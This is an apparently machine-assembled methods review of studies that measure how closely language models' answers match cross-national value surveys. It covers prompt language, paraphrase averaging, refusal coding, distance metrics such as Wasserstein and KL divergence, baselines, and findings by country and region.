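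Every prompt, including those asking for forecasts, ended by telling the model to choose the option that best matched "your view" if it was unsure. That instruction contradicts a forecasting question. If it had any effect, it probably pulled the forecasts toward the model's default answers, so the advantage of forecasting could be larger than the table shows.

Researchers need not always use forecasts, because a good forecast of survey answers is weak evidence about the advice a Jordanian user would get. Telling the model where the user is from comes closer to that situation, but a small change in its answers isn't necessarily a failure. The prompt contains no instruction to adapt, and the user may not want her own country's majority opinion repeated to her.

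Role-play is useful for studying simulated respondents, but it can produce caricatures. In the study by Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, Llama 3.1 began several replies with "Comrade, my answer is" when role-playing a Russian. Gemini 1.5 Pro, answering as a Dutch person, described an ideal job as leading bicycle tours past windmills and tulip fields.

### Prompt language and named cultures

Researchers often translate a prompt and name a culture in it at the same time, but *LLMs and Cultural Values* separated the two changes. Between November 2024 and April 2025, it tested ten models on 39 WVS items and 24 Hofstede items in 11 languages, each paired with one country. It used three versions of the prompt. The first was in the local language and asked for a general human perspective. The second was also in the local language but named the culture, as in "reply from the perspective of a Turkish person".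 The third named the culture in English.

The researchers then checked, question by question, whether a model's answers varied across the 11 countries in the same way as people's answers. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets of answers moved together perfectly, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

| Prompt | WVS questions | Hofstede's dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Local language, general human perspective | 0.23 | 0.10 |
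| Local language, named culture | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| English, named culture | 0.44 | 0.53 |

Naming the culture while keeping the local language raised the WVS correlation from 0.23 to 0.38. Switching from English to the local language while keeping the culture lowered it from 0.44 to 0.38. Switching languages changed the answers about as much as naming a culture did, but mostly in directions unrelated to the differences between people.

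Imperfect translation does not easily explain why local-language prompts did worse overall. The models received the official WVS translations, the same ones interviewers use. The English item on "casual sex" does become a narrower question in the German survey, "sexual intercourse with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships". But Germans had answered the German wording, so this difference should have helped the German prompts.

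With only 11 countries, the correlation for any one question is unreliable, and the WVS averages cover just the 23 questions on which answers varied enough to compare. But the three prompts ranked in the same order on both surveys and for nearly every model. Wedgwood and colleagues found similar results with four newer models. Changing only the language moved three of the models' answers slightly further from those of people interviewed in that language. A researcher who wants to know how a model represents Turkey should therefore name Turkey in the prompt. Prompts in Turkish are still needed to find out what answers Turkish speakers receive.

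### The World Values Benchmark

The wording of a question can affect a model's answers even within one language. Johnson found in 2022 that a model's probabilities could change with the spelling of "organisation" or a capital letter in "God". They also changed when she removed an option that the model rarely favored. In her example, a model asked about the importance of family gives "very important" 84% and "not very important" 7%. When "not at all important" is removed, the figures become 75% and 15%.

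She built her World Values Benchmark at Google to reduce these effects. For each item, she wrote 6 to 20 English paraphrases, such as "Please rate the importance of family in your life". She rescaled the option probabilities for each paraphrase to add up to 100%, then averaged them across paraphrases so that no single wording decided the outcome.

Averaging could not remove the models' preference for certain answer words. They favored "very important" whatever the question was, and gave almost no probability to options containing "rather". To correct for this, Johnson measured each answer's probability in a prompt with no real question, then divided its probability on the survey item by that baseline. For example, if a model gives "important" 75% and "unimportant" 25% on an item, but 60% and 40% with no question, dividing 75 by 60 and 25 by 40 gives 1.25 and 0.625, which rescale to 67% and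 33%. On the religion item, the correction roughly halved the probability that Google's PaLM model gave to "very important".

The next table shows the positions of two versions of PaLM on the Inglehart–Welzel map after each step. The versions have 62 billion and 540 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Higher scores indicate more secular-rational or more self-expressive values.

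| Method | 62B: secular-rational | 62B: self-expression | 540B: secular-rational | 540B: self-expression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One wording per item | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Average of paraphrases | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Paraphrases and word correction | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.63 |

Together, the two steps moved each model about half a unit, to a position near Spain and Luxembourg. With one wording per item, the models had been less than a tenth of a unit apart, although one was almost nine times the size of the other. The method of asking therefore mattered far more than the choice between these two models.

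It is harder to say whether the final position is the most accurate one. Users receive a model's answers with its preference for "very important" included, so the corrected figures don't describe what users see. Johnson acknowledges this choice and says that she wanted to measure associations beneath the preference for particular words. Her thesis also describes the correction in two ways. In one passage she only divides out the model's preference, but in another she replaces it with the pattern of answers in the WVS. That replacement would pull the model's results toward the survey she compares them with, which could help explain why the two versions ended up in almost the same position.

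Nobody can repeat the test, because Google retired the first PaLM in late 2022. The correction needs the probability of each answer option, which many of today's closed models don't provide. A researcher can still write paraphrases of a question and average the answers for any model.

### Fixed choices and freer answers

All of Johnson's prompts kept the survey's fixed answer options. Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, argue that fixed options distort the result. They gave five models the ten survey items used for the Inglehart–Welzel map and told each model to imagine being a 52-year-old married man with higher education from Berlin, Dhaka or New York. They asked each item in four ways: with the usual scale, with the scale reversed, as a proposition on which the model had to "take a clear stance", and as a proposition with an invitation to "feel free to express yourself".

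Reversing the scale changed GPT-4o's answer, though it should have made no difference. Answering as the man from Berlin, the model rated the importance of God at 6 on a scale where 10 meant "very important" and at 8 on one where 10 meant "not at all important". The second answer equals 3 on the original scale, a much less religious response than 6.

The paper's figures only weakly support its main claim that freer answers match people better. With English prompts, the scores averaged over the five models and three countries were 67% for the usual scale, 66% for the reversed scale, 69% for a clear stance and 70% for free expression. These scores give partial credit for near misses. Individual scores rose in some cases and fell in others. When asked for a clear stance, Llama 3.3 rose from 47% to 78% for the United States, while DeepSeek-R1 fell from 89% to 62% for Germany. The results for Bengali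 prompts are best set aside because most of the published scores repeat the English ones, shifted by one column, which looks like a copying error.

The freer versions also changed the question. The survey asks respondents to rate how justifiable abortion is from 1 to 10, while the proposition reads "Abortion is always justifiable." Someone who would choose 7 might well disagree with the proposition. A fairer test of free-text answers would keep the original question and remove only the answer options.

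Kabir and colleagues used GPT-4o to convert the free text into survey answers, and checked 200 of its decisions by hand. About 96% were right. The disagreements were mostly over God, homosexuality and abortion, where GPT-4o readily gave a number to hedged replies that the human readers found hard to place. Those subjects account for three of the map's ten indicators, so overall accuracy can be high even when the errors fall on the answers that matter most.

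Between 5% and 7% of the free replies for Germany and the United States matched no survey answer, compared with none for Bangladesh or, in a later check, the Philippines. The paper suggests that the unmatched replies reflect the values of secular, individualist societies, since some of them called faith a private matter. That may be true of those replies, but others said that an AI has no opinions, which is not evidence of what Germans think.

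### Recording refusals

An answer may be missing because the model declined to discuss a topic such as abortion, stated that it has no values, gave a clear opinion that fits none of the options, or misread the question. Researchers need to record these cases separately, because only some of them are refusals.

In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté show how to set rules in advance for interpreting replies. A number written as a word counts as that number, "between 5 and 7" counts as 6, and a reply that only repeats the text of an option counts as that option. Any other reply counts as missing. By these rules, 93.5% of replies were valid, but the rate varied widely. GPT-4 gave valid answers to 91% of the questions in English but only 36% in Persian when asked for a general human perspective. Across all the models, the questions on national pride and the justifiability of abortion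 had the fewest valid answers. Both are indicators on the Inglehart–Welzel map, so a model's position on the map can depend on the questions it answered least often.

How researchers handle refusals also affects the score. *LLMs and Cultural Values* mentions a study that entered a neutral 3 out of 5 when models would not answer questions about personal feelings, which records a refusal as a moderate opinion. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* discarded refusals and asked again until it had a usable distribution. This keeps the data complete but removes the evidence of reluctance unless the paper also reports the number of attempts.

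Wedgwood and colleagues kept refusals and hedges separate from replies that their software could not read, and reported how many questions each score covered. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best forecasting score, 0.075, but on only 79% of the questions. GPT-5.4 scored 0.073 on 97%. Many of Gemini's refusals were in Arabic, where forecasts tended to bring the largest gains, so the two scores cover different mixes of questions and countries. Ranking the models would require comparing them on the questions that both answered.

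Option probabilities can hide a refusal. If a model is about to write "As an AI, I have no religion", the four answer letters together might hold only 3% of the probability for the first token. Rescaling them to 100% produces a distribution that looks like any other. Evaluators can catch this by saving the total before rescaling and treating an item with a very low total as unanswered.

The other methods require, at minimum, keeping every raw reply and publishing the share of valid answers beside each score, for each model, language and framing. Survey organizations likewise record "don't know" and "no answer" under separate codes. The human percentages usually exclude the people who gave those responses, so the comparison covers only valid answers from both people and models.

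## Measuring the distance between a model's answers and a population's

Researchers have no standard measure of how far a model's answers are from a population's. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) lists 25 earlier studies that together used at least eight different measures. The choice matters because two measures can rank the same models in opposite orders.

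### Scores for a single question

Suppose half of a population chooses option 1 on a four-point scale and the other half chooses option 4. The table compares three imaginary models with this population. A score of 0 means no difference.

| Model's answers | Difference in means | Total variation | Wasserstein distance | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Kullback–Leibler divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
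| Half 2, half 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Infinite |
| A quarter on each option | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 1 |
| Always 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.31 | Infinite |

In the formulas below, pᵢ is the share of people who choose option i, qᵢ is the model's probability for that option, and Σ means "add up over the options".

difference in means = | Σ i × pᵢ − Σ i × qᵢ |

A mean doesn't show how divided a country is. The people's answers average (1 + 4)/2, or 2.5. The model that splits its answers between 2 and 3 also averages 2.5, so the difference is zero, even though nobody gave either of the model's answers.

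total variation = ½ × Σ | pᵢ − qᵢ |

Total variation is the share of answers that would have to change to make the two distributions identical. It equals half the sum of the differences on each option. If people split evenly between 1 and 4 and a model splits evenly between 2 and 3, they differ by 0.5 on each of the four options, so the total variation is 1, the maximum. The measure does not depend on the order of the options, so a model that answers 3 when people answer 4 does as badly as one that answers 1.

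Wasserstein distance = Σ | Pᵢ − Qᵢ |

Here Pᵢ and Qᵢ are the cumulative shares of answers at option i or lower. For options 1, 2 and 3, these are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 for the people and 0, 0.5 and 1 for the 2-or-3 model. The differences are 0.5, 0 and 0.5, which add up to 1. Option 4 adds nothing because both shares are always 1 there. The result is the average number of scale points the people's answers would have to move to match the model's. In this case, everyone at 1 would move to 2 and everyone at 4 would move to 3.

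The 2-or-3 model is the worst of the three by total variation, but the model that always answers 1 is the worst by Wasserstein distance, because half of its answers are three points away from where they should be. Wasserstein distance is usually the better choice for an ordered scale, since few people would consider "rather important" and "not at all important" equally wrong when the correct answer is "very important". However, it assumes that neighboring options are all equally far apart, which nobody has established for most survey scales. When the options have no order, as with a list of national goals, only total variation makes sense. Wedgwood and colleagues used Wasserstein distance for ordered questions and total variation for the rest.

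Researchers usually divide the Wasserstein distance by its largest possible value to make questions with different scales comparable. A distance of one scale point then becomes 1/3 on a four-point scale and 1/9 on a ten-point scale.

A model that gives only one answer can't reach a distance of zero unless everyone in the population agrees. In the example, any one answer, whether 1, 2, 3 or 4, is 1.5 points from the population, or 0.5 after dividing. This partly explains why GPT-5.4's forecasts, which Wedgwood and colleagues scored as single answers, were on average 0.27 from people's answers.

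Real models sometimes concentrate their answers in the middle of a scale. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a ten-point item on which 37% of a group of middle-aged American men chose 10, which indicates strong religious belief. The model put 90% of its probability on 5.

### Why Kullback–Leibler divergence can be infinite

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence comes from information theory. It measures how badly the model's probabilities predict people's answers, compared with the best possible prediction:

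KL divergence = Σ pᵢ × log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Each term divides the share of people who chose an option by the probability the model gives it. If 2% of people choose an option and the model gives it 1%, the ratio is 2. If the model gives it one in a million, the ratio is 20,000, and the ratio grows without limit as the model's probability approaches zero. If the model gives an option zero probability and even one person chooses it, the score is infinite.

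This happens easily in practice, because a researcher who samples a model a hundred times may never see an option that 2% of people chose, even if the model would have produced it on the next try. The usual remedy is to give every option a little probability before scoring. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, did this for a related score by mixing each prediction with 1% of an even spread over all the options. Mixing in 1% gives the 2-or-3 model in the example a KL divergence of 7.6 instead of infinity. Mixing in 0.1% would give 11.0, so the score partly depends on the researcher's arbitrary choice of percentage.

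*Towards realistic evaluation of cultural value alignment in large language models* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) replaced each infinite value with the largest finite one plus 1, which makes one model's score depend on which other results are in the data. The paper's printed formula also puts cumulative shares inside the logarithm, which is not the standard definition, so its figures shouldn't be compared with those of other studies.

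KL divergence also depends on the order in which the two distributions are compared. In Libovický's comparison of national survey results, the divergence between the United States and Britain is 0.07 in one direction and 0.15 in the other. Papers need to state the direction because it can double the result.

Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems. It compares each distribution with the average of the two and takes the mean of the two KL divergences:

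Jensen–Shannon divergence = ½ × KL(p, m) + ½ × KL(q, m), where mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2

The average gives some probability to every option that either side does, so the formula never divides by zero. With base-2 logarithms, the result lies between 0 and 1. Durmus and colleagues used a version of this score in 2023. Like total variation, the score does not depend on the order of the options, which is why the even spread and the model that always answers 1 both score 0.31 in the table.

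### Correlation and distance on the map

A correlation compares two lists of numbers, such as 50 countries' average answers to a question and a model's estimates of them. If x is a country's average and y the model's estimate, and x̄ and ȳ are the means of the two lists, then

r = Σ (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ (x − x̄)² × Σ (y − ȳ)² )

where the sums run over the countries. The result is 1 when the two lists rise and fall together in exact proportion. It does not change if every estimate is too high by the same amount or if all the differences are too small. If three countries average 2, 5 and 8 and a model estimates 7, 8 and 9, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the model is 5 points too high for the first country and has shrunk the differences to a third of their real size.

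Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, report separately how well models estimate the level of ratings, the size of the differences between societies and the pattern of those differences. Their human data are ratings of 150 everyday scenarios by about 25,000 people, mostly students, in 90 societies. On a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, Claude Opus 4.6's estimates were on average only 0.19 too low, so the model would have looked good on level alone. But the differences it estimated between societies were 47% of their measured size, and their correlation with the measured differences averaged 0.23.

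Correlating a model's answers with one country's across many questions tends to give a high figure, because some behavior is unpopular nearly everywhere and a model can get that right without knowing anything about the country. Only a comparison across societies on the same question tests whether the model knows how cultures differ. Eriksson and colleagues found much weaker agreement across societies for the same scenario than across scenarios within a society.

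Distance on the Inglehart–Welzel map is the length of a straight line between two points:

distance = √( (difference on the first axis)² + (difference on the second axis)² )

Because a country's position is an average of its people's scores, this distance has the same weakness as comparing means. A model that gave the national average for all ten indicators would land on or very near the country's point, even if the country were deeply divided on each of them. The distance also has no direction, so two models that are each one unit from Japan may be on opposite sides of it.

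### Relations between answers

All the distances above treat one question at a time or reduce the questions to averages, so they miss how people's answers to different questions are related. Suppose half of a country's people approve of both divorce and abortion, and the other half approve of neither. A model could produce the right 50% for each question but choose the two answers independently. Only a quarter of its simulated people would then approve of both, compared with half of the real ones.

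Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė show that artificial respondents can match the distribution of answers to each survey item while missing the correlations between items. They used a 68-item workplace survey of 263 Lithuanian employees, and built artificial respondents by drawing each answer at random from the real shares for that item. On a scale from 0 to 1, these respondents scored 0.99 for matching the distributions and 0 for matching the correlations. The researchers then tested fourteen models that return a probability for every point on a scale. Drawing answers from those probabilities, instead of rounding to the expected answer, brought the distributions closer to people's but weakened the match on correlations for all fourteen. A stated distribution has the same limitation, because it gives the shares for one question but not how the same people answered another.

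Libovický proposed a score for these relations. He tested four small models from 2023 and 2024 (Llama 3, Mistral, EuroLLM and Qwen 2.5) on 143 WVS questions in English, German and Czech, and compared their answers with those of people in six countries. Each model answered the whole questionnaire in one conversation, so that each run could count as one respondent. He asked for either a number alone or reasoning followed by a number. He also either sampled tokens at random or always took the most probable one.

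His self-correlation distance starts with the correlation between every pair of questions, calculated across people for the survey and across runs for the model. It then combines the differences:

self-correlation distance = √( Σ (model's correlation − people's correlation)² ), summed over all pairs of questions

The published values are too small to be plain sums over 143 questions and were presumably rescaled, so they are useful only for comparisons within the study. The next table gives results for English prompts, with reasoning and random sampling, compared with the United States. The mean squared difference is calculated by rescaling the difference in means for each question to run from 0 to 1, squaring it, and averaging over the questions.

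| Comparison | Mean squared difference | KL divergence | Self-correlation distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral and the United States | 0.022 | 0.26 | 1.62 |
| Llama 3 and the United States | 0.059 | 1.47 | 1.29 |
| Britain and the United States | 0.009 | 0.07 or 0.15 | 0.79 |
| Iran and the United States | 0.046 | 0.34 or 0.41 | 0.95 |

On individual questions, Mistral's answers were about as close to Americans' as those of some Western countries are to each other. But the pattern of correlations between its answers was much further from the American pattern than the Iranian one is. Its answers were also too consistent, correlating more strongly with each other than real people's do. Llama 3 was further from Americans both on individual questions and in the pattern of correlations, but the strength of its correlations was more realistic.

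The sampling method mattered as much as the choice of score. When the software always took the most probable token, Mistral's mean squared difference rose from 0.022 to 0.188, nearly three times the largest gap between any two of the six countries. Libovický recommends drawing at least 100 samples and using more than one score.

His new score also has weaknesses. It puts Germany closer to China (0.64) and Iran (0.66) than to Britain (0.72), probably because answers within each of Germany, China and Iran are only weakly correlated, and weak correlations can't differ by much. If the published figures share a scale, a model whose answers were completely unrelated to one another would be at most 1.66 from the United States, so Mistral's 1.62 is hardly better than such a model's score. Asking the questions in one conversation may also inflate the correlations, because the model can keep its later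 answers consistent with its earlier ones.

Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, asked each question separately and looked at groups instead of individuals. They simulated ten groups from the WVS, including Germans, women and conservatives, in two ways. They told phi-3, a small Microsoft model, to answer as a member of the group, and they used OpinionGPT, a set of phi-3 versions each trained on Reddit posts from one group. Alan Akbik, a co-author of the study, had trained OpinionGPT earlier with two colleagues. Each version gave 500 answers to each of 193 questions.

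OpinionGPT came closer than the simple instruction to people's response distributions for eight of the ten groups. The researchers then calculated how strongly each pair of questions was correlated across the ten groups' average answers, and compared the pattern with that in the survey. A score of 1 would mean the same pattern. Both methods scored poorly, but the simple instruction did better, with 0.16 to OpinionGPT's 0.09. Randomly shuffling the survey's group averages gave about 0, and comparing two halves of the survey gave 0.999.

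Correlations across ten overlapping groups are weak evidence, and they can't show whether the same individuals hold both views. Phi-3 is also far weaker than current models. The study is better evidence that a model can achieve one kind of match without the other than it is that today's models fail at either.

Researchers who use simulated respondents to study which views go together need the relations between answers to be right, but those who only want to know how a model answers one question about divorce can ignore these relations.

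### Baselines

A Wasserstein distance of 0.15 is hard to interpret without knowing what very good and very bad results would be. The best realistic result is above 0, because a survey is a sample and a second sample from the same country would differ slightly. Researchers estimate that difference by randomly splitting the respondents into two halves and measuring the distance between their answers, usually many times.

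*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) compared random halves of a human sample on two psychological scales. The halves were typically 0.02 to 0.09 apart on the scale measuring belief in a just world, and 0.01 to 0.05 apart on the one about gut feelings. A model with a distance of 0.07 would therefore be as good as a second sample of people on the first scale but not on the second.

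The halves also give a ceiling for correlations. If two halves correlate at r, the reliability of the full sample is about 2r/(1 + r), and the square root of that is the highest correlation a perfect prediction could reach. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) ranked questions by how people of different ideologies differed on them, and the halves correlated at only 0.35, which puts the ceiling at about 0.72. One model, trained on an earlier round of the survey, correlated with a half at 0.47. It predicted that half better than the other half of the real respondents did, which is possible because a small human sample contains random noise that a model's prediction need not have.

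A Wasserstein distance that looks small can still be a poor score. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), resampled human data had a distance of about 0.1, and answers spread evenly over the whole scale had a distance of about 0.2. A model at 0.15 would be only halfway between the even spread and the best achievable score.

An even spread is an easy opponent, though. For a study of countries, a guess from the world average is harder to beat. The researcher averages the response distributions of all the other countries and uses the result as the prediction for the country in question. On a question such as the importance of family, where countries differ little, this guess will be close almost everywhere, and a model can get an excellent distance without any knowledge of the country. A simple way to take this into account is to calculate the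 improvement:

skill = 1 − (model's distance / baseline's distance)

If the world average is 0.20 away from a country's answers and the model's answers are 0.15 away, the model's skill is 0.25. A negative skill means the model was further from the country's answers than the world average was. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė applied this calculation to individuals, using other respondents' answer shares as the baseline, and all fourteen of their probability models had negative skill.

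The average of neighboring countries' answers is an even harder baseline to beat. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, had two small models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, simulate respondents to 42 items of the European Social Survey in 30 countries. The average of a country's neighbors predicted its answers more accurately than the models did under any of the prompts he tried, and ranked the countries about as well. The comparison somewhat favors the neighbors' average, which needs recent survey data from nearby countries, but it is fair for Europe, where those data exist. It would be worth repeating with stronger models.

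Distances between countries also help readers interpret a score, as in the table of Libovický's results. A score of 0.046 is easier to understand when it is described as "about as far from Americans as Iranians are."

### What averages hide

Most papers report one score per model, averaged over questions and countries. Averaging over questions weights each topic by the number of questions the survey includes on it. Wedgwood and colleagues' set has 24 questions on morality and worldview and 10 on religion and science, so morality and worldview have more than twice the weight in the score.

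An overall score can also hide a striking result on one question. When Johnson asked a model about not wanting homosexuals as neighbors, its answers were closest to those of Russia and Vietnam and furthest from the Netherlands'. The model's position on the cultural map would not show this, because that question is not one of the map's ten indicators.

Combining different kinds of score causes a similar problem. In the study by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, MiniMax M3 had the highest total score among 47 text-generating models. Its lead came from one component, a test of whether one attitude explains the link between two others, and scores on that test varied a lot from sample to sample. Without that component, an earlier MiniMax model came first.

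When a study covers several countries, the result can depend on whether the researcher averages before or after comparing the model with the population. Suppose that 20% of people in one country and 80% in another consider divorce justifiable, and that a model answers 50% for both. Averaging the two countries' answers first gives 50%, which the model matches perfectly, while comparing within each country and then averaging gives a total variation distance of 0.3, the correct figure for each country.

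Even then, the average can hide which countries have the largest errors. Ten countries at a distance of 0.14 have the same average as nine at 0.10 and one at 0.50. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) found this kind of inequality in the WVS and in a second international survey with different topics. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) reduced the errors by describing simulated people through their values instead of their age or income. The gains were largest for populations that are underrepresented in training data, which a single average would not have shown.

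## What comparisons with surveys have found

Most studies that compare language models with population surveys find that models tend to answer most like people in rich Western countries when the prompt names no country. They also find that naming a country usually moves the models' answers closer to those of people there. Researchers have only recently tested whether models also follow changes in a country's values, and so far the models have done much worse at this.

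### The first large comparisons

Durmus and colleagues published their 2,556 survey questions in 2023 as a dataset called GlobalOpinionQA, which other researchers still use. Their model's default answers were closest to those of people in the United States and a few similar countries, but could still differ widely from them. For example, one question asks people to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans surveyed chose it, as did 49% of people surveyed in Turkey and 83% in Russia.

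Tao and colleagues extended the comparison to 107 countries and territories. They put the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map to five OpenAI models, the newest of which was GPT-4o from May 2024. The default prompt told the model that it was "an average human being", and the researchers averaged the answers over ten wordings of that description. GPT-4o landed 0.20 units from Finland and 0.21 from Andorra, but 4.10 from Jordan, 4.00 from Libya and 3.95 from Ghana. All five models leaned toward self-expression values. (*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) has since repeated the procedure with newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6.)

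The researchers then told each model that it was an average human being born and living in a particular country. For GPT-4o, this reduced the average distance from 2.42 to 1.57 and moved the model closer to 71% of the countries. The remaining error was large, about the same as the distance between GPT-4o's default position and Uruguay. Results also varied widely between countries.

| Country | GPT-4o's distance, no country named | GPT-4o's distance, country named |
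| --- | --- | --- |
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |

GPT-4o's answers matched those of Finns far better by default than when it was told to answer as a Finn. Its default closeness to Finland was therefore not evidence that it could describe Finnish values well. When told to answer as a Finn, it may have exaggerated what it associated with Finland, as models have done with other nationalities.

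### More countries and prompt languages

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, used more questions and compared whole response distributions. They put 144 questions from wave 7 of the WVS, which covered 66 countries and regions, to eight models ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. The models stated a distribution of answers, and the score was 1 minus the normalized Wasserstein distance between that distribution and the survey's, so a perfect match would score 1.

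GPT-5 had the highest average, 0.862. The study gives more detail on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, which scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.895 for Chile, but only 0.788 for Myanmar and 0.786 for Egypt. These scores all look high, partly because many questions get similar answers nearly everywhere, so Liu and colleagues also scored the average human response distribution against each country. This average matched most countries better than DeepSeek-R1's answers did. The two did about equally well for the United States, and the model beat the average only for some developed countries. Chile's score was among the model's best, but the average matched Chile even better.

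The study also tested eight languages in ten countries where the WVS had used a single language. The researchers asked each question in English and in the local language under three conditions. In the first, they named no country. In the second, they told the model to pretend to be from the country. In the third, they gave the same instruction and added five real response distributions from that country as examples. The table gives the average scores of the eight models for the two countries that the paper reports in full.

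| Prompt | China, in English | China, in Chinese | Germany, in English | Germany, in German |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No country named | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.841 | 0.861 |
| Role-play | 0.836 | 0.859 | 0.861 | 0.877 |
| Role-play with five examples | 0.860 | 0.877 | 0.858 | 0.890 |

Switching to the local language helped in all six comparisons, and in more than 82% of the 240 combinations of model, country and condition. These results support adding the local language to whichever method a researcher already uses. The table doesn't fully support the paper's conclusion that language steers models better than existing methods do, because for China, five examples in English improved the match more than switching to Chinese did.

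This contradicts the earlier studies, in which translation alone brought models' answers no closer to those of people who speak the language. The difference may be due to the task. A model that has to estimate percentages for an unnamed population may infer from a question in Chinese that the people are Chinese, but this inference is less useful when the model has to choose one answer. That would explain the gain when the prompt named no country but not the further gain when it named one, so the disagreement remains unresolved. The gains were small, about 0.02 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

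### Who in Europe the default answers resemble

These results all compare a model with a whole country. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared models with individuals, using the answers of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel to the 2023–2024 round of the European Social Survey. The researchers put the survey's questions on values and opinions to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4. The prompts were in English and named no country or group, so the study measured the models' default answers. Each model answered every question 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer.

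For each question, a person's match with a model is

match = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options

If a person answers 5 and the model answers 7 on a scale with 11 options, the match is 1 − 2/11, or 0.82. Each person's score for a model is the average match over all the questions. The average of these scores over all respondents ranged from 0.581 for GPT-5.5 and one version of Mistral Medium 3.5 to 0.745 for Claude Opus 4.7.

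That ranking is weak evidence of which model understands Europeans best. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large had the two highest averages, and both often chose the middle of the scale. A middle answer is at most about half a scale away from any respondent's answer, which limits how much it can lower a model's score under this formula.

The differences between groups of people are more informative, because they were similar across models. Swedes matched the models best on average and Bulgarians worst, with a gap of 0.09, or about one point on an 11-point scale. People with more education, higher incomes and white-collar jobs matched better than others. Protestants scored 0.05 higher than Muslims, who had the lowest average of any demographic group in the study. Women matched slightly better than men. People living on farms or in the countryside matched better than those in big cities, which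 doesn't fit the picture of a model that resembles prosperous city dwellers.

Wightman and colleagues tested whether Bulgarians match models worse only because Bulgaria has fewer of the kinds of people whom models resemble. They reweighted each country's respondents to give all the countries roughly the same demographic mix, and the differences between countries barely shrank. For Claude Opus 4.6, for example, the standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294.

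They also calculated how much of the variation in individual scores each kind of information explained. Country would explain all of the variation between Swedes and Bulgarians if every Swede had one score and every Bulgarian another, and none of it if both countries' scores were spread around the same average. Across the 30 countries, country alone explained between 7.3% (Mistral Large) and 27.8% (Claude Opus 4.6). For each model, country explained at least about as much as 15 demographic facts combined, such as age, income and religion. Combining country with those facts raised the figure to between 27.8% (DeepSeek V4) and 42.8% (Claude Opus 4.7).

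So country is a useful unit for this research, but even with 15 other facts added, more than half of the variation between people remains unexplained. For most of the models, country explained much less on 21 questions that describe an imaginary person and ask "how much is this person like you?" than it did on the broader questions. Wightman and colleagues suggest that the broader questions partly capture a country's political climate and media.

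These results concern whom a model resembles, not whether it can predict what a particular person thinks. Wang's simulation of European respondents tested prediction by giving two small models the demographic backgrounds of 685 real people per country. Within countries, the models' answers had almost no correlation with the respondents' own, even though the pooled test could have detected a correlation as small as 0.02. Larger models may do better.

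### Whether regional models match their own region

If default answers lean toward the West because of who builds the models, a model built elsewhere might lean toward its own region. Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025) tested this for India in *Fluent but Foreign*, comparing six models trained or adapted for Indian languages with six global ones, including GPT-4o. Most of the models were small, with 7 to 24 billion parameters.

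By default, all six Indian models were farther from India on the Inglehart–Welzel map than the United States is, so the average American's answers would be a better guess at Indian values than the models' answers. With other prompts, one Indian model, Sarvam-M, got closer to India than the United States is, but Mistral 3.1, the global model it is based on, was closer still.

The researchers also took 94 questions from GlobalOpinionQA on which Indians and Americans differ, and calculated which way each model leaned:

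lean = (similarity to India − similarity to the US) / (1 − similarity between India and the US)

A lean of +1 is fully Indian and −1 is fully American. If the two countries have a similarity of 0.5, and a model's similarity is 0.55 to India and 0.66 to the United States, its lean is (0.55 − 0.66)/(1 − 0.5), or −0.22. The division makes questions comparable, because a model's two similarities can't differ much when the countries nearly agree. Sarvam-M's average lean was −0.22, further toward the United States than Mistral 3.1's. No Indian model leaned significantly toward India.

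One question was whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. In India, 30% of people said "very good" and 17% "very bad", while 63% of Americans said "very bad". Sarvam-M put 98% of its probability on "very bad". This is closer to the American responses than the Indian ones, but far more lopsided than either. A developer might reasonably want a model to reject military rule, so this mismatch is not necessarily a fault.

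Questions about customs have correct answers, so failures are easier to identify. Regional training also did little to improve performance on these questions. Sarvam-M answered 79% of 46 questions about Indian customs correctly, compared with 81% for Mistral 3.1. Another Indian model, Gajendra, scored 45%, down from 57% for the Llama 2 model it came from. Only Aryabhatta improved on the model it came from, rising from 50% to 53%. In a separate experiment, 115 Indian participants wrote short texts, most of them with suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M. Suggestions from both models made the writing more Western or presented Indian culture as exotic.

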